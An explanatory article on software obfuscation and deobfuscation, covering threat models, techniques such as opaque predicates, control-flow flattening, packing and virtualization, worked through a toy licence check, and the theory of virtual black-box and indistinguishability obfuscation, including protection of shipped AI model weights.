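# Software obfuscation and automated code analysis: can disguised programs and model weights stay protected?

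## What obfuscation protects, and from whom

Software obfuscation rewrites a program so that it computes the same results but is harder to analyse. Companies use it to keep competitors and pirates from taking apart the programs they sell, and malware writers use it to get their code past virus scanners. Deobfuscation undoes or bypasses the obfuscation to recover a readable or usable form of the program.

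Programmers were disguising code before there was much money in it. They often did it as a joke, such as hiding a message for users to find, and since 1984 a contest has rewarded creatively unreadable C programs. Disguise became more consequential when malware began to use it. The Brain virus of 1986, probably the first for MS-DOS, intercepted attempts to read its code and returned innocent code instead. *Protecting Software through Obfuscation* (Schrittwieser, Katzenbeisser and colleagues, 2016) traces an arms race between developers and analysts back to early cases like Brain, and examines whether obfuscation could keep pace with progress in code analysis. At the time, almost all newly discovered malware carried some obfuscation, as did commercial products such as Skype.

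*A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations* (Collberg, Thomborson and Low, 1997) requires a disguised program to match the original only in what a user experiences. If the original finishes normally, the disguised version must also finish and produce the same output. If the original crashes or runs forever, the disguised version may finish or not. It may also be slower, use more memory, or create files and send network messages that the original did not, as long as the user never notices.

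### What is worth hiding

The secrets in a program can be data or code. A media player may carry a cryptographic key that unlocks films, and other programs carry passwords for a remote service. Secret code includes trade-secret algorithms and the licence check that stops people from running a program without paying. In the 1990s, small developers worried more about a rival lifting one algorithm than about someone copying a whole application. Copyright law covers copying the whole application, but the theft of an algorithm is hard to detect and expensive to litigate. Malware writers use obfuscation to hide what their programs do.

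AI models add another kind of data: weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model computes. A developer who ships a model inside a phone app ships the weights with it.

An attacker rarely needs to understand a whole program. Schrittwieser and colleagues illustrate this with a program that contains a cipher and a built-in secret key. An analyst might want only to extract the key, to find where the cipher starts, or to copy the decryption routine into another program without understanding how it works. People have broken copy protection by putting an extracted decryption routine into a counterfeit player that ignores the usage rules. Fully understanding the cipher is a more ambitious goal than any of these, and obfuscation that prevents it may do nothing to stop an analyst from extracting the key.

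### Why encryption does not settle the matter

Encrypting a program does not protect it from the person who runs it. Encryption scrambles data so that nobody can read it without a key, which works when the sender trusts the recipient and fears someone in between, but here the sender fears the recipient. InformIT's *What Is Surreptitious Software?*, the opening chapter of a 2009 textbook by Collberg and Nagra, explains that the customer has to be able to run the program, so at some point the program and its secret must exist unencrypted on the customer's machine. An attacker can wait until then and copy them from memory.

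*Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), a study of machine-learning models in mobile apps, describes two apps whose encryption failed to protect their models. One ran its models inside a customised browser window and decrypted them with a script that was itself encrypted and loaded only while the app was running. The researchers found the models by dumping the app's memory. The other app encrypted each model separately, then bundled them into an archive and encrypted that too. The researchers' extraction tool still recovered six model buffers, of 200 to 800 kilobytes each, because it did not rely on the encrypted files.

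There are two ways around this, and obfuscation is for cases where neither is suitable. The first is to decrypt and run the program inside protected hardware, so that the owner of the machine has no readable copy to intercept, although Collberg, in *Engineering Code Obfuscation*, notes that attackers have broken into tamper-resistant hardware too. The second is to keep the program on a server and sell only its answers. Collberg, Thomborson and Low called this the most secure approach, since users never hold the program. The drawback in 1997 was poor performance over slow networks, so they suggested running the valuable part on the server and the "bread-and-butter code" locally.

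### The man at the end

Most computer security assumes a trustworthy user and an outside attacker, such as a man in the middle who eavesdrops on the connection between a customer and her bank. *Software Protection* (Falcarin, Collberg and colleagues, 2011) instead describes a man-at-the-end attacker, who controls the machine on which the protected program runs. He can read, run and alter the program as he likes.

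The attacker also has good tools. *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2024) lists debuggers, emulators and even custom operating systems, which together expose the program's internal state at any moment of a run. Collberg adds that a defender should assume the attacker also knows exactly how the protection system works, including its source code. This is the standard assumption in cryptography, where a cipher has to stay safe when everything except the key is public. It is harsher for obfuscation, because much of the protection depends on the attacker not yet having worked something out.

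The attacker can be an ordinary user rather than a professional pirate. Collberg's examples include a householder who tampers with a smart electricity meter to avoid paying, a player who alters a game to gain an advantage over others, and a teenager who modifies Snapchat so that it keeps pictures it is supposed to delete.

Those three people are tampering, and obfuscation alone does not stop tampering. *Watermarking, Tamper-Proofing, and Obfuscation* (2000) classifies defences by the attack they counter. Obfuscation counters reverse engineering, which means finding out how a program works. Tamper-proofing counters modification. The program checks itself, for instance by computing a checksum over its own code, and stops running or produces wrong results if someone has changed it. Watermarking counters piracy by hiding an identifier in each copy, so that the vendor can trace a leaked copy to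 its buyer, but it does not keep the contents secret. Encryption differs from all three because encrypted code must be decrypted before it can run, whereas most obfuscated code runs in its disguised form.

In practice vendors combine the defences. An attacker must find a self-check before removing it, so vendors often use obfuscation to hide the tamper-proofing.

### Reading an undisguised licence check

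Take a program that asks for a licence number *x* between 0 and 255, which fits in 8 bits, and accepts it if

(x XOR 90) + 7 = 100.

XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. This check is too small for a real product, but it is enough to show what the tools do.

A program reaches the customer as machine code, a string of bytes. A disassembler translates those bytes into the processor's individual instructions. For the licence check, with *x* in the 8-bit register `al`, the result might look like this:

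```
xor  al, 90
add  al, 7
cmp  al, 100
jne  reject
```

The last line jumps to the code for rejection if the numbers are unequal. A decompiler goes further and turns the machine code back into something like source code, here a single `if` statement containing the formula above. Analysts also draw a control flow graph, a map of a program's blocks of instructions and the jumps between them. This one has three blocks, one for the check and one for each outcome, acceptance or rejection.

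The analyst can work out *x* from this alone. Subtracting 7 from 100 gives 93. XOR undoes itself, so *x* is 93 XOR 90. In binary, 01011101 XOR 01011010 is 00000111, or 7. Each step is reversible, even though 8-bit addition wraps round at 256, so 7 is the only number that the program accepts. The arithmetic takes perhaps a minute by hand. The analyst could instead write a loop that tries all 256 values. An analyst who only wants the program to run can delete the jump to `reject` without learning the number.

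Static analysis means studying a program without running it, such as by working the answer out from the listing. Trying values is a form of dynamic analysis, which means running the program and observing what it does. A third technique, symbolic execution, runs the program on an unknown *x* instead of a specific value and collects the equation that *x* must satisfy. It then passes the equation to a solver, a program that finds values satisfying such conditions or shows that none exist.

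### What each kind of analysis gets wrong

Static and dynamic analysis fail in opposite directions, and obfuscators exploit both failures.

A static analyser has to account for every possible run of a program, but no general method can determine, for every program, which branches will ever execute. To miss nothing, the analyser must keep every jump it cannot rule out. Suppose someone adds a line to the licence check that jumps to block B if *x* × *x* + *x* is odd. The sum is always even, because it equals *x* × (*x* + 1) and one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so block B never runs. An analyser that cannot prove this has to leave B in the graph, along with everything B appears to lead to. Schrittwieser and colleagues describe obfuscation in general as a source of such over-approximation, meaning an analysis that includes behaviour that never occurs.

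More precision takes more computing time, so most practical tools compromise between the two. The simplest disassemblers translate byte after byte from the start of the program, and can miss code that is reachable only through a jump. Better ones follow the jumps, but miss many whose destination the program calculates while running. Other methods can resolve these jumps too, but may take considerably more computing time. A practical tool may therefore include code that never runs and miss some that does.

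A dynamic analyser makes no such guesses, because it records what the program does as it runs. When the licence check runs on 12, the trace shows that 12 XOR 90 is 86, that adding 7 gives 93, and that the program rejects the input. It doesn't show what happens when the program accepts an input, and 255 of the 256 possible inputs would leave the same gap. An analyst can try all 256, but trying every licence number of a realistic length isn't feasible. Malware that waits for a particular trigger poses the same problem to anyone watching it in a laboratory. Symbolic execution helps by calculating an input that reaches each branch, until the equations become too hard for the solver or there are too many branches.

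A program cannot fully hide what it does while it runs. Code that rewrites itself in memory defeats most static tools, but a dynamic analyser still records each instruction as the processor executes it. Human analysts switch between the two approaches, using a trace to find the interesting region and a decompiler to read it.

### Potency, resilience, stealth and cost

If every disguise leaks some information, a developer needs a way to describe how good each one is. Developers traditionally use four terms for this. Three come from the 1997 taxonomy, and the same researchers added the fourth the following year.

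Potency is the confusion that a transformation adds for a human reader. Write *E*(*P*) for the complexity of the original program on some standard measure, such as its length or the number of conditions in it, and *E*(*P′*) for the complexity of the disguised version. Then

potency = *E*(*P′*) / *E*(*P*) − 1,

and any value above zero counts as potent. The licence check contains one condition. Add two pointless ones, "if 5 equals 2" and "if 2 is greater than 1", and the count rises to three, for a potency of 2. No reader would be confused for long, and a simple tool would strip both conditions out. Collberg, Thomborson and Low (1998), in *Manufacturing Cheap, Resilient, and Stealthy Opaque Constructs*, use the same sort of junk to show why potency alone is a poor guide.

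Resilience is a disguise's resistance to an automatic deobfuscator. It combines the effort of writing the deobfuscator with the time and memory needed to run it. The writing effort grows with how much of the program the disguise involves, so a trick confined to a few consecutive instructions is easier to undo automatically than one spread over several procedures. For the resources needed to run the tool, the taxonomy distinguishes only between running times that grow polynomially with the size of the problem and those that grow exponentially. The resilience ratings, from lowest to highest, are "trivial", "weak", "strong", "full" and "one-way", the last for changes that destroy information outright, such as deleting variable names.

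Stealth, the 1998 addition, is how well the new code blends in with the old. A test of whether some 512-bit number is prime may resist every automatic tool, but in an ordinary program it sticks out "like a sore thumb", and a person will quickly notice it. Stealth depends on the surrounding code, so the same test could go unnoticed in a program full of cryptography.

Cost is the extra time and memory that the disguised program uses. It too depends on placement, because an added instruction that has a negligible effect at the top of a program can slow it severely inside a loop that runs a million times.

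In *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria*, De Sutter (2025) acknowledges that researchers have long agreed that these four qualities are the relevant ones, but he finds the existing definitions unsatisfactory.

### Making the attack a bad investment

None of the four terms implies that a secret will stay secret. De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues write that practical protections cannot completely prevent attacks, and that an attacker with enough time and resources will always succeed. For legitimate software, they set the aim of giving the attacker a negative return on investment. An attack is worth making when its yield exceeds its cost. A defender can raise the cost through obfuscation, or lower the yield by giving each customer a differently disguised copy, since a crack that took a month to develop may then open only one copy.

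Many secrets lose their value over time, so how long protection must last depends on the secret. A game earns most of its revenue shortly after release, and Collberg and Nagra suggest that its developer may be content if protection holds off piracy for a few extra weeks. A secret key that guards a whole film catalogue presumably has to last much longer.

The calculation is reversed for malware, whose author needs a positive return and gets one if the disguise holds until the program has stolen enough money or done enough damage. An antivirus company may have to judge hundreds of thousands of samples a day and can give each very little attention, while a competitor studying a single valuable algorithm can have an expert work on it for weeks. A disguise that is good enough against the antivirus company can easily be useless against the competitor.

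## The main ways to disguise a program, 1993 to 2015

One of the oldest ways to disguise a program is to insert instructions that do nothing useful. Cohen (1993), in *Operating system protection through program evolution*, used this garbage code to generate many equivalent versions of a program automatically. University of Auckland lecture slides on the paper list his other methods, including swapping instructions for equivalent ones, changing their order, adding and removing jumps, and encoding the program so that it decodes itself when it runs. Cohen complained that defences stay the same while attacks change, so he varied the copies, hoping that an attack on one would fail on the next.

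Malware writers had the same idea at about the same time. Since the early 1990s they have used polymorphic engines, which generate a different-looking version of a virus for each infection so that scanners cannot recognise it by its bytes. So many techniques first appeared in malware that Schrittwieser and colleagues found it hard to attribute them to their inventors. Other techniques came from compilers, which rearrange loops and split work between processors to make programs faster, which often also makes them harder to read.

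Collberg and colleagues wrote their 1997 taxonomy in response to Java. Java programs are distributed as bytecode, an intermediate form that retains nearly all the information in the source code, so they are easy to decompile. Obfuscators sold at the time mostly removed formatting and scrambled names, and Thomborson (2000) still described commercial products that way. The taxonomy went much further and sorted transformations by what they target: the code's layout, its data, its control flow, or the weaknesses of particular deobfuscation tools.

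Schrittwieser and colleagues instead group the methods into three families. Data obfuscation changes how a program stores its values. Static code rewriting changes the instructions before the program ships, and the customer's machine runs them without further changes. Dynamic code rewriting makes the code that runs differ from the code visible in the file.

### Changing how the program stores its data

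Here is the licence check again, as a decompiler might show it:

```
t = (x XOR 90) + 7
if t == 100: accept
else:        reject
```

An analyst who knows that the program compares something with 100 can simply search for that number. One remedy in the taxonomy is to store a variable in an unnatural form, for example by keeping 8*t* + 3 wherever the program would have kept *t*. The check becomes:

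```
t = 8 * (x XOR 90) + 59
if t == 803: accept
else:        reject
```

The program still accepts only the licence number 7, since 7 XOR 90 is 93 and 8 × 93 + 59 is 803. The new *t* can reach 2,099, so it needs 16 bits instead of 8, and the program does one extra multiplication. The encoding defeats a search for 100, both in the file and in memory, because the program never converts *t* back. It hardly slows down an analyst who can read the formula, and Collberg and colleagues concede that ordinary compiler analysis can undo an encoding this simple. Mixed Boolean-arithmetic expressions are a more elaborate version of the same idea, disguising a simple computation by mixing bitwise logic with ordinary arithmetic.

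An obfuscator can also split a value. Suppose the program stores the result of the check in two bits and treats it as true when they differ. Then 00 and 11 both mean false, so a line that stores 00 and a line that stores 11 look different but do the same thing. Arrays can be split, merged or given extra dimensions. Merging two arrays, or flattening a two-dimensional one into a single row, lowers the program's score on the complexity measures behind potency. Collberg and colleagues regard that as a flaw in the measures, because flattening an array hides the programmer's reason for giving it two dimensions.

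Text often reveals more than numbers, because an analyst can use a message such as "invalid licence" to find the code that displays it. An obfuscator may therefore replace the message with a function that builds it letter by letter at run time. White-box cryptography goes further and merges a secret key into the cipher's code. Most other data obfuscation hinders only static analysis, because the original value reappears in memory when the program uses it.

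### Adding code that never runs

Garbage code in the licence check might add 13 to *t* and then subtract 13. Schrittwieser and colleagues call this irrelevant code, which runs without affecting the result. Dead code never runs, so it takes up space but no time. To pass for real code, it needs a condition in front of it that looks as if it could be true or false.

An opaque predicate is such a condition. The obfuscator knows its outcome, but an analyst finds it hard to determine. Thomborson believed that he and his co-authors were the first to use opaque predicates to disguise a program's control flow, in 1997. In the licence check, one might look like this:

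```
if x * (x + 1) is even:
    t = (x XOR 90) + 7
else:
    t = (x XOR 33) + 18
if t == 100: accept
else:        reject
```

The second formula is a decoy. An analyst who solved it would get 115, which the program rejects.

The condition has to hold on a real processor, where 8-bit arithmetic wraps round at 256. Wrapping subtracts a multiple of 256, which is even, so an even product stays even. If *x* is 255, *x* + 1 wraps to 0 and the product is 0. Many familiar facts about whole numbers are no longer always true when arithmetic wraps. If an obfuscator relied on *x* + 1 being greater than *x*, the program would run the decoy code whenever *x* was 255.

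Opaque predicates mainly obstruct static analysis, which has to keep every branch it cannot rule out. Here the control flow graph grows from three blocks to six. Each run needs an extra addition, multiplication, test and jump, and the decoy takes up space. This overhead is negligible in a check that runs once.

This predicate is weak. Collberg and colleagues use a similar one, that *x*²(*x* + 1)² is always divisible by 4, and admit that automatic theorem provers can handle it. They suggest using an unsolved problem instead. The Collatz conjecture holds that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd, but nobody has proved this. An obfuscator can put such a loop in front of real code, starting from a random number below about 4.3 billion. People had checked every number up to 700 billion, so the developer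 knows that the loop will finish, but a tool that requires a general proof cannot confirm it.

Watching the program run is a simpler attack. A condition that comes out the same way in thousands of runs is probably opaque, but deleting it is risky because genuine conditions, such as a test for leap years, can behave the same way. Collberg and colleagues also propose countermeasures. In one, a condition that varies chooses between two differently disguised copies of the same code, so both branches can run. In another, two opaque predicates share a hidden counter, which one raises and the other lowers by the same large amount. If an analyst removes only one of them, the counter overflows and the program stops with an error.

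### Flattening the control flow

Opaque predicates add false paths to the graph. Control-flow flattening hides the order of the real blocks by routing all jumps through one central dispatcher. The steps in ISSISP's *obfuscation I* (2017), a set of summer-school slides, are to draw the control flow graph, make each block a numbered case inside an endless loop, and end each block by setting a variable that selects the next one. With the calculation and the comparison as separate blocks, the licence check becomes:

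```
next = 2
loop forever:
    switch next:
        case 0: accept; stop
        case 1: if t == 100: next = 0
                else:        next = 3
        case 2: t = (x XOR 90) + 7
                next = 1
        case 3: reject; stop
```

This too is a defence against static analysis. The original program has three possible moves: from the calculation to the comparison, and from the comparison to either acceptance or rejection. Here every move passes through `switch`. An analyser that merges all its information at that point loses the value of `next`, so it must assume that cases 1 and 2 can each lead to any of the four cases. That makes eight possible moves in a program with four blocks, and the number grows roughly with the square of the number of blocks. A dynamic analyser is much less affected, because a trace lists the blocks in the order they ran.

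The dispatcher runs before every block, so it runs three times in this check. The relative slowdown is greatest where blocks are short. The rewritten program is also larger because it includes the dispatcher and an extra assignment for each block.

In the version above, an analyst can undo the flattening by reading the value that each block assigns to `next` and redrawing the graph. Wang, Hill and colleagues (2000), in *Software Tamper Resistance*, made this harder with aliasing, which gives the same memory location more than one name. For example, the program might write 3 to the location that *p* refers to, where *p* is a pointer, a variable that holds a memory address. If that location might be `next`, the analyst can't tell which block follows without knowing where *p* points, which in turn depends on which blocks have already run. Wang and colleagues proved that analysing such programs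 precisely is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. The proof concerns the worst case, so a particular flattened program may still be easy to analyse.

Flattening can also prepare a program for other transformations. The *Flatten* manual page for Tigress, an obfuscator that uses Wang's algorithm, recommends flattening two functions before merging them, so that their blocks mix more thoroughly.

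### Throwing the names away

A Java programmer might call the licence check `isLicenceValid` and its input `licenceNumber`. Name scrambling replaces these with names like `a` and `b`. It doesn't affect the program's speed, and Collberg and colleagues consider it much more confusing than removing formatting, because names tell a reader what the code is for. Programs shipped as machine code usually contain few names to begin with.

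Flattening hides the order of a program's blocks but can't remove it, because the processor needs that order to run the program. The processor doesn't need the names, so scrambling can remove them. If a second program does the same arithmetic on a discount code and calls its function `isDiscountValid`, the two functions can be identical after scrambling, byte for byte. A deobfuscator given those bytes can't tell which original they came from, however long it runs, so whichever name it prints will be wrong for one of them. A tool can still guess a sensible name from how the code uses a variable, such as `i` for a loop counter, and a good guess may be all a reader needs.

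A Java program calls the standard library by name, so an obfuscator can't rename those calls without breaking them. It can supply its own version of the library with new names, but this makes the program larger.

### Packing

All the versions so far sit in the file in the form in which they run. Packing stores code compressed or encrypted and restores it only at run time. In machine code the licence check takes eight bytes, written here in hexadecimal, with a rejection routine that starts ten bytes further on:

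```
34 5A 04 07 3C 64 75 0A
```

A very simple packer could XOR each byte with the hexadecimal number 55 and add a routine that reverses this:

```
data = 61 0F 51 52 69 31 20 5F
for each byte b in data:
    write (b XOR 55) to memory
jump to the start of that memory
```

The numbers 90, 7 and 100 (5A, 07 and 64 in hexadecimal) no longer appear in the file. A disassembler finds the unpacking routine and eight bytes that look like data, so packing obstructs both static analysis and scanners that look for known byte patterns. If the packer changes the 55, all eight stored bytes change too, which is how polymorphic malware makes each copy look different. The unpacking routine itself must remain executable.

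A packed program starts a little later and needs memory for the restored code, but then runs at full speed, and compression may make the file smaller. Many vendors packed harmless software partly for that reason, using commercial tools such as ASPack and Themida or the open-source UPX. Malware authors used many of the same tools.

An analyst can copy any encrypted program's code from memory once it has been decrypted. Some packers therefore decrypt the code in small pieces, each just before it runs, using keys derived from other parts of the code. A related method ships the program with deliberately wrong instructions and corrects them just before they run. For example, a licence check could contain a comparison with 31, which another part of the program changes to 100 before the check runs. The University of Arizona's *Handout 16* reserves the term "dynamic obfuscation" for programs like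 these, which keep changing while they run and so interfere with dynamic analysis as well.

### Virtualization

A packed program eventually turns back into ordinary machine code. A virtualized one doesn't. Virtualization translates code into instructions for a custom interpreter shipped with the program. The licence check needs only four invented instructions:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 17 | copy *x* into *t* |
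| 203 *n* | replace *t* with *t* XOR *n* |
| 64 *n* | add *n* to *t* |
| 9 *n* | accept if *t* equals *n*, otherwise reject |

The check is now a list of seven numbers, and the processor runs only the interpreter:

```
code = 17, 203, 90, 64, 7, 9, 100
i = 0
loop forever:
    switch code[i]:
        case 17:  t = x;                 i = i + 1
        case 203: t = t XOR code[i+1];   i = i + 2
        case 64:  t = t + code[i+1];     i = i + 2
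        case 9:   if t == code[i+1]: accept
                  else:              reject
                  stop
```

Decompiling this program produces a readable version of the interpreter, which looks much the same whatever program it is running. The licence check appears to a static analyser only as data. The analyst has to work out what each invented instruction does and write a disassembler for them before starting on the check itself. Dynamic analysis still works, because the processor does eventually calculate *x* XOR 90, but in the trace that step is surrounded by the interpreter's own fetching, comparing and jumping.

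The seven numbers above still include 90, 7 and 100 in plain view, but real protectors encrypt them. *XuanJia* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes how commercial products such as VMProtect, Code Virtualizer and Obsidium break each original instruction into smaller operations and replace the function with a short stub that hands control to the interpreter. They usually include only the operations that the program needs, so that an analyst can't reconstruct the whole invented language from one sample. Newer protectors have dropped the central `switch` because reverse engineers learned to recognise it. Instead, each operation ends by calculating the address of the next.

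A disguised program may still leak information through its error-handling tables. When an error interrupts a C++ function, the operating system reads tables that describe the function's layout and the clean-up it needs. Encrypting these tables would crash the program, so VMProtect and Code Virtualizer leave them readable, and Obsidium avoids virtualizing functions that might raise such errors. According to Zou and colleagues, current decompilers use the tables to recover part of the control flow. Their own obfuscator gives the operating system substitute tables and keeps the real ones encrypted inside the interpreter.

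Virtualization, which Collberg and colleagues called table interpretation in 1997, usually makes code ten times slower for each level of interpretation by their estimate, so running one interpreter inside another would make it about a hundred times slower. The seven numbers take up less space than the original eight bytes, but the program must also include the interpreter, which accounts for almost all of the total size when the function is this small. Some tools regain speed by keeping translated copies of frequently used code in memory. Ghosh, Hiser and Davidson (2017) point out in *Software Protection for Dynamically-Generated Code* that the processor runs these copies directly, which gives an attacker something to modify.

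A developer would therefore virtualize the licence check but not a video decoder. Collberg and colleagues designed a Java obfuscator, Kava, to make such choices automatically. The user sets a desired level of obfuscation and a maximum overhead, and the tool applies transformations one at a time until it reaches either one. It can also use profiling data to keep high-overhead transformations out of the code where the program spends most of its time.

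### Interfering with the analyst

Anti-debugging code tries to detect or disrupt the analyst's tools. A debugger lets an analyst pause a program to inspect it, which takes time. The licence check can therefore read the clock before and after the calculation, and reject every number if a step that should take less than a microsecond took two seconds. It can also look for breakpoints, which many debuggers set by overwriting an instruction in memory. Other tricks target a single tool. HoseMocha, an early Java program, added instructions after every `return` statement that did nothing except crash the Mocha decompiler.

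These tricks add almost nothing to a program's size or running time. They mostly obstruct dynamic analysis, although some, like HoseMocha, target static tools. An analyst can find and delete them because they are themselves code. A timing check may also misfire on a slow or busy computer and lock out a paying customer.

Keys derived from the environment are harder to remove. Riordan and Schneier proposed in 1998 that a program should contain no key at all and instead calculate one from data that it finds on the machine. If the data are wrong, the key is wrong too and the code stays encrypted. Malware can use this to stay unreadable on every computer except its target. The licence check could do something similar with the licence number:

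```
key = hash(x)
decrypt the rest of the program with key
run the result
```

A hash function scrambles its input in a way that is hard to reverse. This version contains no comparison with 100 and no jump to delete, and an analyst who lacks the right number cannot read the remaining code or watch it run. The protection works only if there are too many possible values to try. Here there are only 256, so an attacker can test each one and see which produces a working program. Anyone who already has a valid number, including every paying customer, can also decrypt the code. The only slowdown is a single decryption, but a program that takes its key from the customer's hardware may stop working when the customer replaces a part.

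### A different copy for each customer

Software diversity applies Cohen's idea to commercial products. The obfuscator makes new random choices for each copy. In one customer's licence check, 203 might mean XOR and 64 might mean addition, while another customer's copy uses 12 and 180, with the operations in a different order and different garbage between them. An attack tool that looks for 203 works on the first copy but fails on the second.

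Diversity makes an attack on one copy harder to reuse on another, but only if the attack depends on details that differ between them. A tool that ignores the invented instructions and records what the processor calculates may work on both copies. Diversity does not make any single copy harder to analyse, and it adds little to each copy's running time. The vendor has to build and test many versions of the same program, however, and an error report from one customer may refer to code that nobody else has.

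## What can be proved, and the attempt to hide keys in code, 2001 to 2026

None of the techniques described so far comes with a proof that an attacker will fail. Cryptographers normally want one, or at least a proof that breaking a scheme would mean solving a mathematical problem that no one has yet solved. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) showed that obfuscation in its ideal form can't meet that standard, a result they first presented in 2001.

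### The virtual black box

If the vendor keeps the licence check on its own server, a customer can learn only whether the server accepts a given number. With an ideal obfuscator, the customer could learn no more from a copy of the check on their machine. Barak and colleagues call such a program a virtual black box. An attacker who has the obfuscated code can efficiently compute only what he could also compute by submitting inputs and reading the outputs.

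Write *O*(*P*) for the obfuscated version of a program *P*. It must compute the same function as *P*, and its size and running time may be only polynomially larger. The security condition is that for every efficient attacker *A*, who reads the code, there is an efficient simulator *S*, who can only query *P*, such that

| Pr[*A*(*O*(*P*)) = 1] − Pr[*S* with queries to *P* = 1] | is negligible.

Negligible means that the gap shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*² or any similar fraction as the program's size *n* grows. The attacker outputs a single bit, such as the answer to "does the key begin with a 1?" Barak and colleagues deliberately chose this modest requirement because proving that a weak definition can't be met also rules out stronger ones. If attackers could output anything, one could output *O*(*P*) itself, a working copy of the program, which nobody could produce from queries for most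 interesting programs.

### Why no obfuscator can do this for every program

The proof needs two small programs. Pick two long random secrets, *a* and *b*, of say 128 bits each:

```
C(x): if x == a: output b
      else:      output 0

T(Q): run the program Q on input a
      if the result is b: output 1
      else:               output 0
```

*T* is a tester. Its input is the code of another program, and it checks whether that program turns *a* into *b*.

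An attacker who holds the code of both programs, however well disguised, can run *T* on *C* without knowing *a* or *b*. The disguised *C* still outputs *b* when given *a*, and the disguised *T* still checks for that, so the result is always 1.

Someone who can only send queries has to guess *a* to get anything but 0 out of *C*, and after a trillion guesses his chance of having hit it is about 3 in 10²⁷. Querying *T* is no easier, because he would have to submit the code of a program that turns *a* into *b*. He can't submit the black box itself, since he doesn't have its code, and any program he writes would have to contain a lucky guess at *b*.

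Someone with no information could also be right about *C* by always answering 1, so Barak and colleagues need a second program to reach a contradiction. They add a dummy that outputs 0 on every input. Running *T* on the dummy gives 0, except in the rare case where *b* is 0. The attacker with the code therefore answers 1 when he has *C* and 0 when he has the dummy. Someone limited to queries can't tell the two programs apart, so he must answer 1 about equally often for both. He therefore can't match the attacker with the code in both cases, as the definition requires.

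So far the attacker has two programs, but they can be combined into one with an extra input bit that selects *C* when it is 0 and *T* when it is 1. The attacker fixes the bit at 0 to get a program for *C*, fixes it at 1 to get a program for *T*, and runs the second on the first.

If the programs are circuits, which accept inputs of a fixed size, the obfuscator might enlarge *C* until it no longer fits into *T*. Barak and colleagues solve this with a tester that outputs *a* in encrypted form and evaluates one logic gate at a time on encrypted bits, so an attacker can check a circuit of any size in small steps. This version assumes that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Any efficient obfuscator would itself supply such a function, so the conclusion that no efficient obfuscator can meet the definition needs no unproven assumption.

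In one family of programs, anyone who holds any program with the same behaviour can reconstruct the complete original source code, while someone who can only query the program learns practically nothing. Giving the obfuscator unlimited computing time doesn't help, nor does letting the disguised program make occasional mistakes.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but methods may still exist for particular kinds of program. Barak and colleagues admit that their counterexample is "somewhat contrived", since few real programs have one half that tests the other. Restricting the obfuscator to simple programs does little to avoid the problem, however. If factoring large numbers is as hard as cryptographers believe, the counterexample fits into very shallow circuits, and a class of programs too weak to contain it would also be too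 weak for much of cryptography.

Point functions are a case where obfuscation may succeed. A point function outputs 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others, so the licence check, which accepts only 7, is one. With a realistically long licence number, the developer could store a hash of the number instead of the number:

```
if hash(x) == stored_hash: accept
else:                      reject
```

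Reading this code lets an attacker test guesses, but he could already do that by running the program. Barak and colleagues cite work by Canetti and others, from 1997 onwards, that achieves a form of obfuscation for point functions with specially designed hashes. The protection covers only the number, not the jump to the rejection routine.

Even a perfect virtual black box can't hide a function that an attacker can learn from queries. An attacker can learn the 8-bit licence check, for example, by trying every input. If the attacker suspects that a program computes *mx* + *c*, two queries are enough to find the formula. If input 0 gives 5 and input 1 gives 8, the formula is 3*x* + 5. Formally, such functions are the easiest to obfuscate, because the code reveals nothing that queries don't. In practice, the obfuscation protects nothing except perhaps the way the programmer wrote the formula.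 The same limit applies to AI models, since attackers can copy some of what a model does from its answers, however well the developer hides the weights.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues proposed a weaker goal that their proof does not rule out, called indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). A method meets this goal if, for any two programs of the same size that compute the same function, no efficient attacker given an obfuscated version of one can identify which program it came from more than negligibly better than by guessing.

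The licence check accepts *x* if (*x* XOR 90) + 7 = 100. Another programmer might have written (*x* XOR 33) + 62 = 100. The two checks have the same length and both accept only 7. After iO is applied, nobody can efficiently work out whether the original contained 90 and 7 or 33 and 62. The definition does not guarantee that the licence number itself stays hidden, because every version accepts it.

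If time doesn't matter, iO is easy. An obfuscator can list all programs of the original's size in alphabetical order and output the first one that computes the same function. Both versions of the check then become identical, bit for bit, so no trace of the original wording survives. But the search is long even for the licence check, which took eight bytes of machine code, because there are about 18 billion billion strings of eight bytes.

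Barak and colleagues proved that iO is in a sense as good as any other obfuscator, although its guarantee sounds weak. Suppose some excellent method turns *P* into *P′*. The developer can pad *P* with useless code until it is as large as *P′*. The two programs then have the same size and behaviour, so an attacker can't tell their iO versions apart. Anything he could learn from the iO version of *P*, he could also learn from the iO version of *P′*. And anyone who holds *P′* can run iO on it, so the iO version of *P* reveals no more than *P′* does. The developer doesn't need to know what the excellent method is to get this protection.

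Efficient iO would also have the side effect, unwelcome to vendors, of removing watermarks that leave a program's behaviour unchanged. If a marked copy and an unmarked copy were padded to the same size and obfuscated, the results would be indistinguishable. A watermark could survive only if it changed what the program does on some input.

### Building it, from 2013 to 2026

In 2013, Garg and colleagues published a candidate construction for obfuscating all circuits, and programmers soon tried to run such schemes. Apon, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation*, combined ideas from several papers and obfuscated a 16-bit point function on a rented 32-core machine. Obfuscation took about seven hours, running the result once took about three, and the obfuscated program filled 31 gigabytes. They called this "almost nearly practical". Banescu, Ochoa and colleagues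 (2015), in *Idea*, implemented the 2013 construction and found it "far away from being practical".

By 2016, an obfuscated 80-bit point function needed more than 10 gigabytes of memory and three minutes to run, according to Communications of the ACM. Cryptographers now consider the techniques behind that result insecure, so it is weak evidence of how fast a secure version would run.

Jain, Lin and Sahai gave iO much firmer foundations in 2021 with a construction that rests on well-established assumptions. It is also far slower, because the program passes through a long series of transformations, each with a huge overhead. Sahai told Communications of the ACM that even estimating the total was not practical. Cini, Lai and Woo (2025), in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE*, note that the construction is not secure against quantum attackers, which is why much recent work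 looks for a replacement based on lattices, the grid-like structures behind many quantum-resistant ciphers.

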